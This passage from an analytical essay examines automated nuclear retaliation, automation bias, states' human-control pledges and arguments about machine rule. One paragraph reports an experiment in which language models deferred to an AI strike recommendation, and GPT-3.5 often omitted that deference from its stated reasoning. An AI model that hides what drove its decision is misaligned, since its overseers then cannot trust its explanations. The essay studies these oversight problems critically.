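The manual mode of Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 proposal would already provide much of what they want, namely faster detection and advice, without delegation. Automatic mode would also work when the president is dead or out of reach, and the president could announce it to an enemy. The value of announcing it is doubtful, because a president who can switch the system to automatic in a crisis can presumably switch it back, and an enemy may suspect that this has already happened.

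The trigger is also more dangerous than Perimeter's. The American system would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons without having to wait for an explosion, so a convincing false alarm could set it off. Lowther and McGiffin present this as an improvement over an automated "dead man" switch. A system that waited for explosions and the loss of the leadership would lose the silos, but it would avoid most false alarms and its threat would still be automatic.

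The proposal had few supporters in the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called himself the strongest proponent of military AI but said that nuclear command was the "one area where I pause", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). A reply from the think tank CSIS conceded that Lowther and McGiffin might be right about the shortage of time, but argued that they had underestimated the risk that AI would cause a catastrophic mistake.

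### Testing automatic threats on members of parliament

Nobody can run an experiment on whether a dead hand prevents nuclear attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the related question of whether people give way more readily to a nuclear threat when a computer would carry it out. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

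Some people read that Putin would make the final decision himself. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if their sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group also read that the system was switched on.

The first survey covered 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Automation raised their average estimate of the chance of a Russian nuclear strike, if NATO intervened, by 12.3 percentage points. When the threat was automated, 20 per cent strongly opposed intervening, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the sentences stating that a computer, or Putin, would have the final say. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically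 significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put both versions, in random order, to 117 members of parliament. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten people. But they did not find the automated threat more credible. On average, they put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in both versions.

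Oddly, automation made the threat more effective without making it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The automated system is unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with it, so the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for it and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. We cannot tell from the survey which is right. Because each MP saw both versions, some may have guessed the purpose of the comparison, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this design is sound.

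These results give only limited support to the premise about deterrence. Putin's threat in the scenario protects a conquest, and people have good reason to doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war over Estonia. A threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country is already more believable, so automating it would add less credibility. Even in the Estonian case, the MPs gave the human threat a 39 per cent chance of being carried out. The findings also suggest that an aggressor, and not only a defender, could use an automatic system.

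The survey also avoided the problem that Dr Strangelove noticed, because it told people that the system existed and was running. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It would not show an enemy its source code, which might reveal a weakness, and it would be tempted to bluff to get the benefit of the threat without the danger. They reply that reasonable suspicion might be enough to make an opponent cautious. If so, a state could get much of the deterrent effect by pretending to have the machine, which is a reason not to build it.

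Some of the effect may come from fear of a malfunction. In the first survey, automation added more than 13 points to people's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake. The MPs showed no such difference. This fear is useful to a government trying to frighten an opponent, but that government also faces the risk of a malfunction.

### The price in accidents

Whether automatic retaliation is worth having depends on how many attacks it prevents and how many accidents it causes. Let a be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without automation and b the yearly chance with it. Let e be the yearly chance of accidental launch that automation adds. If an attack and an accidental launch do equal harm, automation pays only if

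a − b > e

The table applies this to some invented cases.

| Yearly chance of attack without automation | Attacks that automation prevents | Automation pays if it adds fewer accidental launches than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Half | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | All | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 1 in 2,000 years |
| 1 in 50 | Half | 1 in 100 years |

Automatic retaliation can prevent only attacks that would otherwise have happened. If ordinary deterrence keeps the yearly chance of attack down to 1 in 10,000, a machine that deters every attack lowers the overall risk only if it causes fewer than one accidental launch in 10,000 years on average. By the rule used earlier for testing missile-defence software, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 years of operation without an accidental launch.

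The last row is the best case for automation. It corresponds to switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet leadership reportedly planned to do and as Lowther and McGiffin suggest. When war is likely, a machine can prevent more attacks, so it may be worthwhile even if it causes more accidents. But e probably rises in a crisis too, because forces are moving and an enemy may be interfering with the sensors.

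A supporter could object that presidents can also launch by mistake. If the machine were less likely than a president to act on a false warning, e would be negative, and automation would be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody. The case for it would then depend on accuracy rather than commitment. However, the equation leaves out attacks that happen despite the deterrent. A president might respond to one with restraint, or find out that it was an accident, while an automatic system would retaliate in full.

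If both sides automated their response to incoming missiles, an accident in one system could set off the other, so each country would bear the risk of its enemy's faults as well as its own. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces instead, partly because a government that expects its weapons to survive an attack has less reason to automate their use.

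## Human control: whether a supervisor can correct the machine

Most governments with nuclear weapons say they favour a compromise in which machines may advise but a person decides. Supporters of delegation object that this defeats the machine's purpose, because a person takes longer to decide and, by overruling the machine, may bring back the errors it was meant to remove.

A supervisor who approves everything the machine recommends only delays its decisions, while one who often overrules it will catch some errors but also reject good decisions. Suppose a machine sorts radar tracks into friendly and hostile and gets 1 in 100 wrong. Over 10,000 tracks it makes 100 errors. A supervisor who overrules 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones corrects 80 errors but adds 495 new ones. With the 20 errors the supervisor missed, the total is 515, about five times as many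 as the machine would make alone.

Real teams of people and machines often have this problem. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, so they are weak evidence of how well people catch a rare and disastrous mistake.

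### When a veto is worth having

The radar example treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not when the decision is whether to launch. Let q again be the chance that an attack is real when the machine recommends a launch, F the harm of launching on a false warning, and M the harm of failing to answer a true one. Let c be the chance that the supervisor stops a mistaken launch, and d the chance that the supervisor stops a justified one. The veto reduces the expected harm if

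(1 − q) × c × F > q × d × M

The earlier formula for an officer who refuses at random is the case where c equals d.

If 99 in 100 of the launches the machine recommends are justified, and a mistaken launch does as much harm as a missed response, a veto is worth having only if the supervisor is more than 99 times as likely to stop a mistaken launch as a justified one, and hardly anyone is that discerning. But if half of the recommended launches are mistakes, and a mistaken launch does four times as much harm as a missed response, the veto is worth having even if the supervisor is three times as likely to stop a justified launch as a mistaken one.

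The objection to supervision is therefore strong if somebody has shown that the machine is very accurate. Nobody can show this for nuclear attacks, because there is no record of real ones. A government that believes q is 0.99 when it is really 0.5 would remove a veto that it badly needs.

A veto also takes time. A country with submarines at sea has that time, but a defence against missiles in their boost phase does not. If there is time, the veto's value depends on how far c exceeds d, that is, on how well supervisors can tell when the machine is wrong.

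### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Supervisors can fail in two opposite ways, both of which have led to deaths. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is known to be more reliable.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched its missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian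 F-14 fighters. The captain believed these reports and authorised the launch.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry, however, found that Aegis had the right data but did not label the aircraft an airliner on screen. It showed the altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The military code probably came from a different aircraft, on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The crew expected an attack and, under great stress, misread the data to fit that expectation.

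The Patriot, an American air-defence system, failed in the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew queried its identity electronically and got no reply. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

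On 2 April, Patriot radars reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. By the usual account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot of an American Navy F/A-18. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and the organisation's habit of relying on the automatic settings made it easier.

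Training crews to trust their machines more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely, and training them to trust machines less would have had the reverse effect. Both crews lacked a quick way to check. On the *Vincennes*, an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing might have been enough. The battery that shot down the Tornado had poor communications with its headquarters, which was better placed to know about friendly aircraft nearby. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, officers had satellite and radar data that did not pass through the faulty computer, and they recognised the error within minutes.

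### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Accidents are too few and too varied to show how often people make each kind of mistake. Horowitz and Kahn looked for a pattern in a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In some rounds they got no advice and had to keep their first answer. In the others, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

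People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to recognise its limits. People were most likely to follow a human when the adviser was well tested, but more likely to follow an AI when it was still in testing.

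Participants were sometimes right to change their answers, since the advice was often correct. They had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser that had passed extensive tests. The survey is therefore better at identifying who is open to a machine's advice than who trusts it too much.

Kahn and colleagues examined good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a printed guide. In 9.0 per cent of these rounds, the survey group switched to a wrong answer that an AI had recommended. The cadets did so in 3.9 per cent.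 Both figures include rounds where the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives about 18 per cent for the survey group and 8 per cent for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues report that the public and the cadets rejected correct advice at similar rates, in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent of rounds respectively. They conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions is about 524), so they seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people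 may keep their answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, although it may not come from their training in AI. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can do a task themselves are better placed to spot bad advice. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they were told about the adviser, changing their answers almost twice as often when it was described as well tested. Among the young members of the public, the description made almost no difference.

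An undergraduate thesis came closer than either study to putting people in the position of a nuclear commander. Its experiment was modelled on Petrov's situation in 1983, when a computer reported an attack but other evidence gave reason to doubt it. The 113 participants each worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they found out what North Korea had done. Some participants also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

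Of those who had seen the AI perform well four times, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI. When the AI had made one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, 9.1 per cent launched.

Participants knew that the AI's assessment used the same 25 indicators they could see, yet many of them gave it more weight than their own reading. However, the percentages imply that only about 11 of 35 people launched in the first group and 3 of 34 in the second, and most participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident general.

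The third group's result suggests that letting operators see the machine fail during training could be an easy remedy. But the AI was wrong in the final crisis, so the experiment could not show whether the same people would also have ignored a correct warning. Their trust may have become better calibrated, or it may simply have fallen. Seeing the machine fail raised c in the formula, but the experiment did not measure the effect on d.

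The thesis also tested language models in the supervisor's place. GPT-4 launched in none of ten runs without the AI's advice and in four of ten with it. The older GPT-3.5 launched in none without the advice and in nine with it, and in five of those nine its explanation did not mention the advice. Both models are now obsolete, and ten runs are very few. Still, an AI that defers to another's conclusions is not an independent check on it, and its explanation may not reveal that it has deferred.

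A more reliable machine could make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved a thousand correct recommendations has had little practice at rejecting a wrong one. Armed forces can counter this by inserting false recommendations into exercises, though operators may learn to expect them only there.

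### What the nuclear states have promised

Governments have mostly addressed human control with brief promises. The Arms Control Association has collected statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Several come from papers for the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits them to negotiate on disarmament.

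| State | Source of the statement | What is to stay in human hands |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022, and the joint paper | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever AI its strategic systems use |
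| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by the leadership (unofficial translation) |
| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons systems under human control |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Comment on a 2024 UN resolution | "nuclear weapons employment decisions", a principle it supports and urges others to endorse |

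The American, British and French wording covers more than the rest because it includes the word "informing". Taken literally, it requires human involvement in producing the warnings and assessments that reach the president, as well as in the decision. The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covered only the decision, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but it was the first time the United States and China had agreed on the point.

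The US Congress adopted a narrower version in section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. It declares that AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The rule covers officers passing on the order and launching the missiles, but not the information on which the president decides. In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to the broader version in its report to the NPT conference, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

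These pledges differ in what they would rule out. In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand, a machine would authorise a response that the president had chosen in peacetime. A government could argue that the decision remains under human control because a person made it in advance, and that might be enough to meet the Biden–Xi statement. The automatic mode is harder to reconcile with the broader American wording, since no person would confirm the attack or take part in ordering the response. If Perimeter leaves the final step to officers in a bunker, as some Soviet accounts suggest, Russia can operate it and still give human judgement a "decisive role". All seven statements would permit a president to approve a machine's recommendation within seconds, without understanding it.

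The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations. As of July 2026, the main nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice or enforce it. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements because international law does not define it. Russia's objection has some merit, but Russia could propose a definition if it wanted one.

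Verification would be harder than agreeing on definitions. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a computer's recommendation needs approval. The difference between a manual and an automatic mode might be one setting in a program that no state would let its enemies inspect. Even seeing an operator at a console would prove little, because an inspector could not tell whether that person ever rejects a recommendation.

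Some of the commitments have less to do with AI than they seem to. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the joint American, British and French paper does not mention AI at all. The US State Department used nearly the same sentence in a draft of its declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the final version does not refer to nuclear weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. It calls on states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias, which none of the seven nuclear pledges mentions.

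### The votes at the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI (resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). It urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to tell other states, voluntarily and within the limits of national security, how they carry out these policies.

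A committee of the General Assembly approved the draft resolution on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) states that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained, and India and Pakistan presumably did too.

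Four governments that had promised human control therefore voted against a resolution demanding it. Their promises may still have been sincere, because the resolution asked for more than a person in charge of launching. It called for control over the whole command system, including sensors and communications, and for published policies that others could examine. It also presented these steps as a stopgap until states eliminate nuclear weapons, an aim that nuclear powers regularly vote against. Britain and France did not oppose a second resolution that day, on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. This suggests that they objected more to outside scrutiny of their nuclear forces than to rules for AI. But a state that meant only to keep a person in charge of launching would have lost little by saying so again, and it could have abstained to register its doubts about the rest.

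Diplomacy made little progress in 2026. The NPT review conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On 21 November, 128 states agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Those talks concern weapons that choose their own targets, not systems that advise a president.

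On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has such weapons, called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

### AI before the decision

Even a binding and verifiable ban on automatic launch would not stop AI from shaping what the president sees. US Strategic Command, which would carry out a launch order, wants more of this kind of AI. Its commander argued in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". By March 2026 his successor was describing AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, because they help it interpret huge streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce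 the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes both statements as signs of danger.

There is a case for wider use of AI, since faster analysis could give a president more time to think. Even some critics see benefits. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, acknowledged that AI could improve awareness of a situation and identify threats more accurately. In 2025 the commander of US Strategic Command told the Senate that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

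It is less certain that the president would get the extra minutes. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. With it, about 20 people could match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. During the war with Iran in 2026, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. The military used the time it saved to attack more targets sooner. Similarly, if both sides in a nuclear crisis speed up their analysis, each may expect the other to decide faster. Fausto warned that this could leave fewer chances to calm the crisis, and that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex machines as well as the intentions of other states.

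Jack Shanahan, a retired general, makes the most detailed case for restraint. He was enthusiastic about military AI but in 2019 made an exception for nuclear command. He considers automatic launch the gravest danger, but one that is well understood and fairly easy to forbid. He is more worried about AI in systems that nobody classes as nuclear, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and office software. Suppose a language model summarises reports of troop movements and omits a sentence saying they are part of an exercise. An analyst relies on the summary, and a second program uses the analyst's assessment. By the time a warning reaches the president, all the pledges have been kept and several people have approved the warning, but none of them knows about the missing sentence.

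Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, and that governments map how AI in other systems could affect a nuclear decision. Disclosure would help only if it came early, because in a real crisis, he writes, there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He also worries about AI that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers. If a state came to doubt that its submarines would survive, it would have more to lose by failing to respond to an attack, and would be under more pressure to launch quickly or automatically. AI could therefore make it harder for people to keep control of the launch decision, even if AI played no part in the decision itself.

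He is less persuasive when he concludes that machines cannot replicate deductive reasoning, contextual understanding or common sense. Computers have been making deductions for decades, and the other two claims become harder to defend as systems improve. His argument about hidden influence does not depend on these claims, because users would be less likely to check the work of a more capable adviser, even though it would make fewer mistakes.

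Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal decision procedures. Strategic Command's statement six months later is consistent with his finding, because a command can rely on AI for much of its work without using it to recommend a launch. But the statement does show that a promise about the launch decision covers only a small part of how a command might use AI. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, policymakers long focused mainly on autonomous weapons when they considered military AI, and have paid more attention to its other uses only since 2023.

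This suggests that human control requires more than the presence of a person. Supervisors need some evidence that has not passed through the machine, enough time to examine it, and a real ability to say no. A tool like Pathfinder, which merges data from hundreds of sensors, may give a more accurate picture than any single radar. But if officers can see only the merged picture, they lose the separate sources that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Keeping a few simple instruments outside the merged system would reduce efficiency somewhat, but it would let officers check the system's output.

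### The president as the only guardrail

President Trump has taken the opposite extreme from machine rule. Axios reported that in September 2026 he rejected calls for guardrails on AI and said that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was speaking about AI in general, and his administration had promised in May to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. But his remark nearly describes the American nuclear launch procedure, in which the president alone makes the decision.

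A president can weigh political facts that sensors can't detect, can telephone the other side, and has to answer for the result, while a slow committee might miss the deadline. But even a brilliant president's judgment is of limited use when the only information available is wrong. A president who is told that both satellites and radars have detected an attack has about seven minutes to find a reason for doubt, and no separate instruments to check. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers far below the head of state questioned the computer's report before any leader had to act on it.

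## Authority: whether deciding better gives a right to rule

If a machine decided better than any president or parliament, people would be wise to take its advice. Under machine rule they would also have to obey it, and officials could force those who refused. Supporters of machine rule justify this with the premise that whoever decides better is entitled to decide.

David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, separates two claims in that premise, one about authority and one about legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands give people a moral duty to obey. It has legitimacy if the process that produced those commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. A state that jails people for not paying a tax has power over them, but it lacks authority if they had no duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately if jailing them is wrong.

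### The case for rule by the competent

In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none has learned to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach steering. They call the one person who understands the stars and winds a useless stargazer. The passengers would be safer if that person steered, and Plato concluded that philosophers should rule.

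A navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers normally choose which port. Plato thought that philosophers would also know what was good for the city. To be a ruler of this kind, the machine in this argument has to be better than people at choosing goals as well as at working out how to reach them.

Modern supporters of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, usually want to change elections rather than abolish them. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to better-educated people. The American philosopher Jason Brennan made the best-known recent case for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), which compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted someone out of spite, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict. Brennan thinks people likewise have a right not to live under decisions made by ignorant or irrational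 voters. In one of his proposals, everyone votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and supplies details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate decides the result.

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2004) denies that anyone has a basic right to political power. He borrows a principle from a play by Bertolt Brecht, that things belong to the people who are good for them. On this view, people have a right to political power only as far as giving them that power has the best consequences overall. Birth therefore gives nobody a right to political power, whether to rule as a noble or to have an equal vote as a citizen.

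Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, argues that if a government could function well only by being undemocratic, people would have a duty to cooperate with it. The paper compares this to a case in which a boat full of refugees sinks off a beach. Some of the people on the beach are trained lifeguards, and only they can organise the others quickly enough to save everyone at little risk. The others have a duty to help effectively, so they have a duty to obey the lifeguards, even though they never agreed to.

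Arneson's argument does not by itself justify rule by a superior machine, because he rejects the claim that competence alone gives a right to rule. Experts might pass better laws and still leave people worse off, for example if losing the vote made citizens less public-spirited and less willing to cooperate. He supports democracy because he thinks it has the best results in present conditions. To satisfy him, a supporter of machine rule would have to show that a whole society does better under the machine, and no society has tried it.

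Arneson also sees a weakness in epistocracy. A test can measure knowledge of public affairs or skill at strategic reasoning, but people can use both for bad ends, and nobody knows how to write a neutral test of whether someone can recognise what is just. Machines raise the same problem, because one might get top marks in every examination and still have terrible goals.

### "What makes you boss?"

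Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that these people should rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Even in medicine, where nobody would put a diagnosis to a vote, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

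In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund argues that if knowing best gave a right to rule, and Catholics happened to be right about what the law should be, they would have the right to impose their laws on everyone else. He thinks this is clearly wrong, and that the argument is no better if economists replace Catholics. Nor is it obviously better if a machine does.

Estlund proposes instead that a justification for political power must be acceptable from all qualified points of view. Many mistaken views qualify, so an atheist can reject the pope's authority even if the pope does know God's will. Crazy or vicious views do not, so a Nazi's objection has no weight. Estlund leaves open exactly which views qualify.

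Accuracy still matters. Tossing a coin would be as fair as holding an election, but nobody would accept it as a way to choose a government. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the right answer. Democracy has to do better than chance and be the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view. A more accurate machine that some reasonable people rejected would not meet this standard.

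The economist Bryan Caplan sided with the experts in his reply, *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and pointed out that majorities boss people around too. In his view, a panel of economists that stopped a majority from imposing a tariff would be protecting consumers from the majority. He found it more arrogant to give orders without knowing better than to give them because one knows better. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he added that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that majorities are bosses and that bosses can be legitimate, but he denied that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

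Caplan has a point about circularity. People who favour epistocracy reject equal votes, and they are neither crazy nor vicious. If their view qualifies, democracy seems to fail Estlund's test too, and if it does not, he appears to have chosen the test to suit democracy. Estlund's best answer is that democracy does not rank citizens. He suspects that no ranking of citizens as better or worse political judges could win general acceptance, which would leave equal votes as the default.

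A machine might avoid this difficulty because it could rule without placing any citizen above another. The philosopher Niko Kolodny values democracy because it lets people live as equals. As Arneson reads him, people would still be equals if nobody had any influence and a random process that no citizen controlled made the decisions. An independent machine could perhaps preserve equality in the same way. But if some people can adjust the machine's goals, they have far more power than everyone else. Letting nobody adjust the goals would avoid this inequality, but then nobody could correct a mistake.

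People would also have to recognise that the machine was the better judge. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens in a divided society usually have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different ones. An invented example shows how much depends on choosing the right expert. A citizen judges policies correctly 70 per cent of the time. One machine is right 95 per cent of the time and a rival is right 40 per cent of the time, but both sound equally confident. If t is the chance that the citizen picks the better machine, obeying the chosen machine gives the right answer with probability

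0.95 × t + 0.40 × (1 − t)

This is higher than 0.70 only if t is above about 0.55. A citizen who chose between the machines by tossing a coin would do slightly better by ignoring both.

### Hidden and incomprehensible systems

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher applies Estlund's argument to computers. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information used to make decisions, and so shape what people can do. People may be in, on or out of the loop.

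Danaher distinguishes two worries about such systems. One is that they are hidden, because they gather and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. He treats this mainly as a matter of privacy, but secrecy also limits participation, since people can't challenge a rule they have never seen. The other is that they are opaque, so people could not understand them even if the government published every detail. He thinks opacity has received too little attention.

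Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. Staff used to keep similar goods together, so anyone could learn where things were. In Amazon's system, an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is room, and workers need an algorithm to find it. They know the system saves space, but they cannot follow how it works or do the job without it. Danaher fears that government could also come to depend on algorithms people cannot follow, as it adopts useful programs one by one.

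He argues that a decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding. If a program looks for likely tax evaders, taxpayers should know more than its purpose. They should be able to question the factors it uses, though they need not understand every detail. Trade secrets and government secrecy often prevent this. Machine learning produces rules that even its programmers may be unable to explain, and programs interact with one another in ways that no single person has worked out.

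Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, and that algorithms can improve both. They may catch more tax evaders, and could be less prejudiced than officials if their designers are careful. He does not conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. He considers several ways to keep the benefits without shutting people out of decisions, but doubts that any would be enough by itself.

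| Remedy | How it might help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A right to human review | A person can check and overrule the program | Reviewers may not understand it, and if only specialists do, they become a new elite |
| Drugs or implants that improve thinking | More citizens could follow complex decisions | Some programs would be beyond even the cleverest people |
| Citizens monitor officials with their own devices | Officials lose some of their advantage in information | Recordings do not explain how a program reached its decision |
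| Personal AI assistants | Each citizen's assistant explains the other programs | Citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant, and might simply defer to it |

He also considers merging human minds with computers, which he calls fanciful. His best hope is a right to review combined with some kind of enhancement, but he doubts the enhancement will arrive in time.

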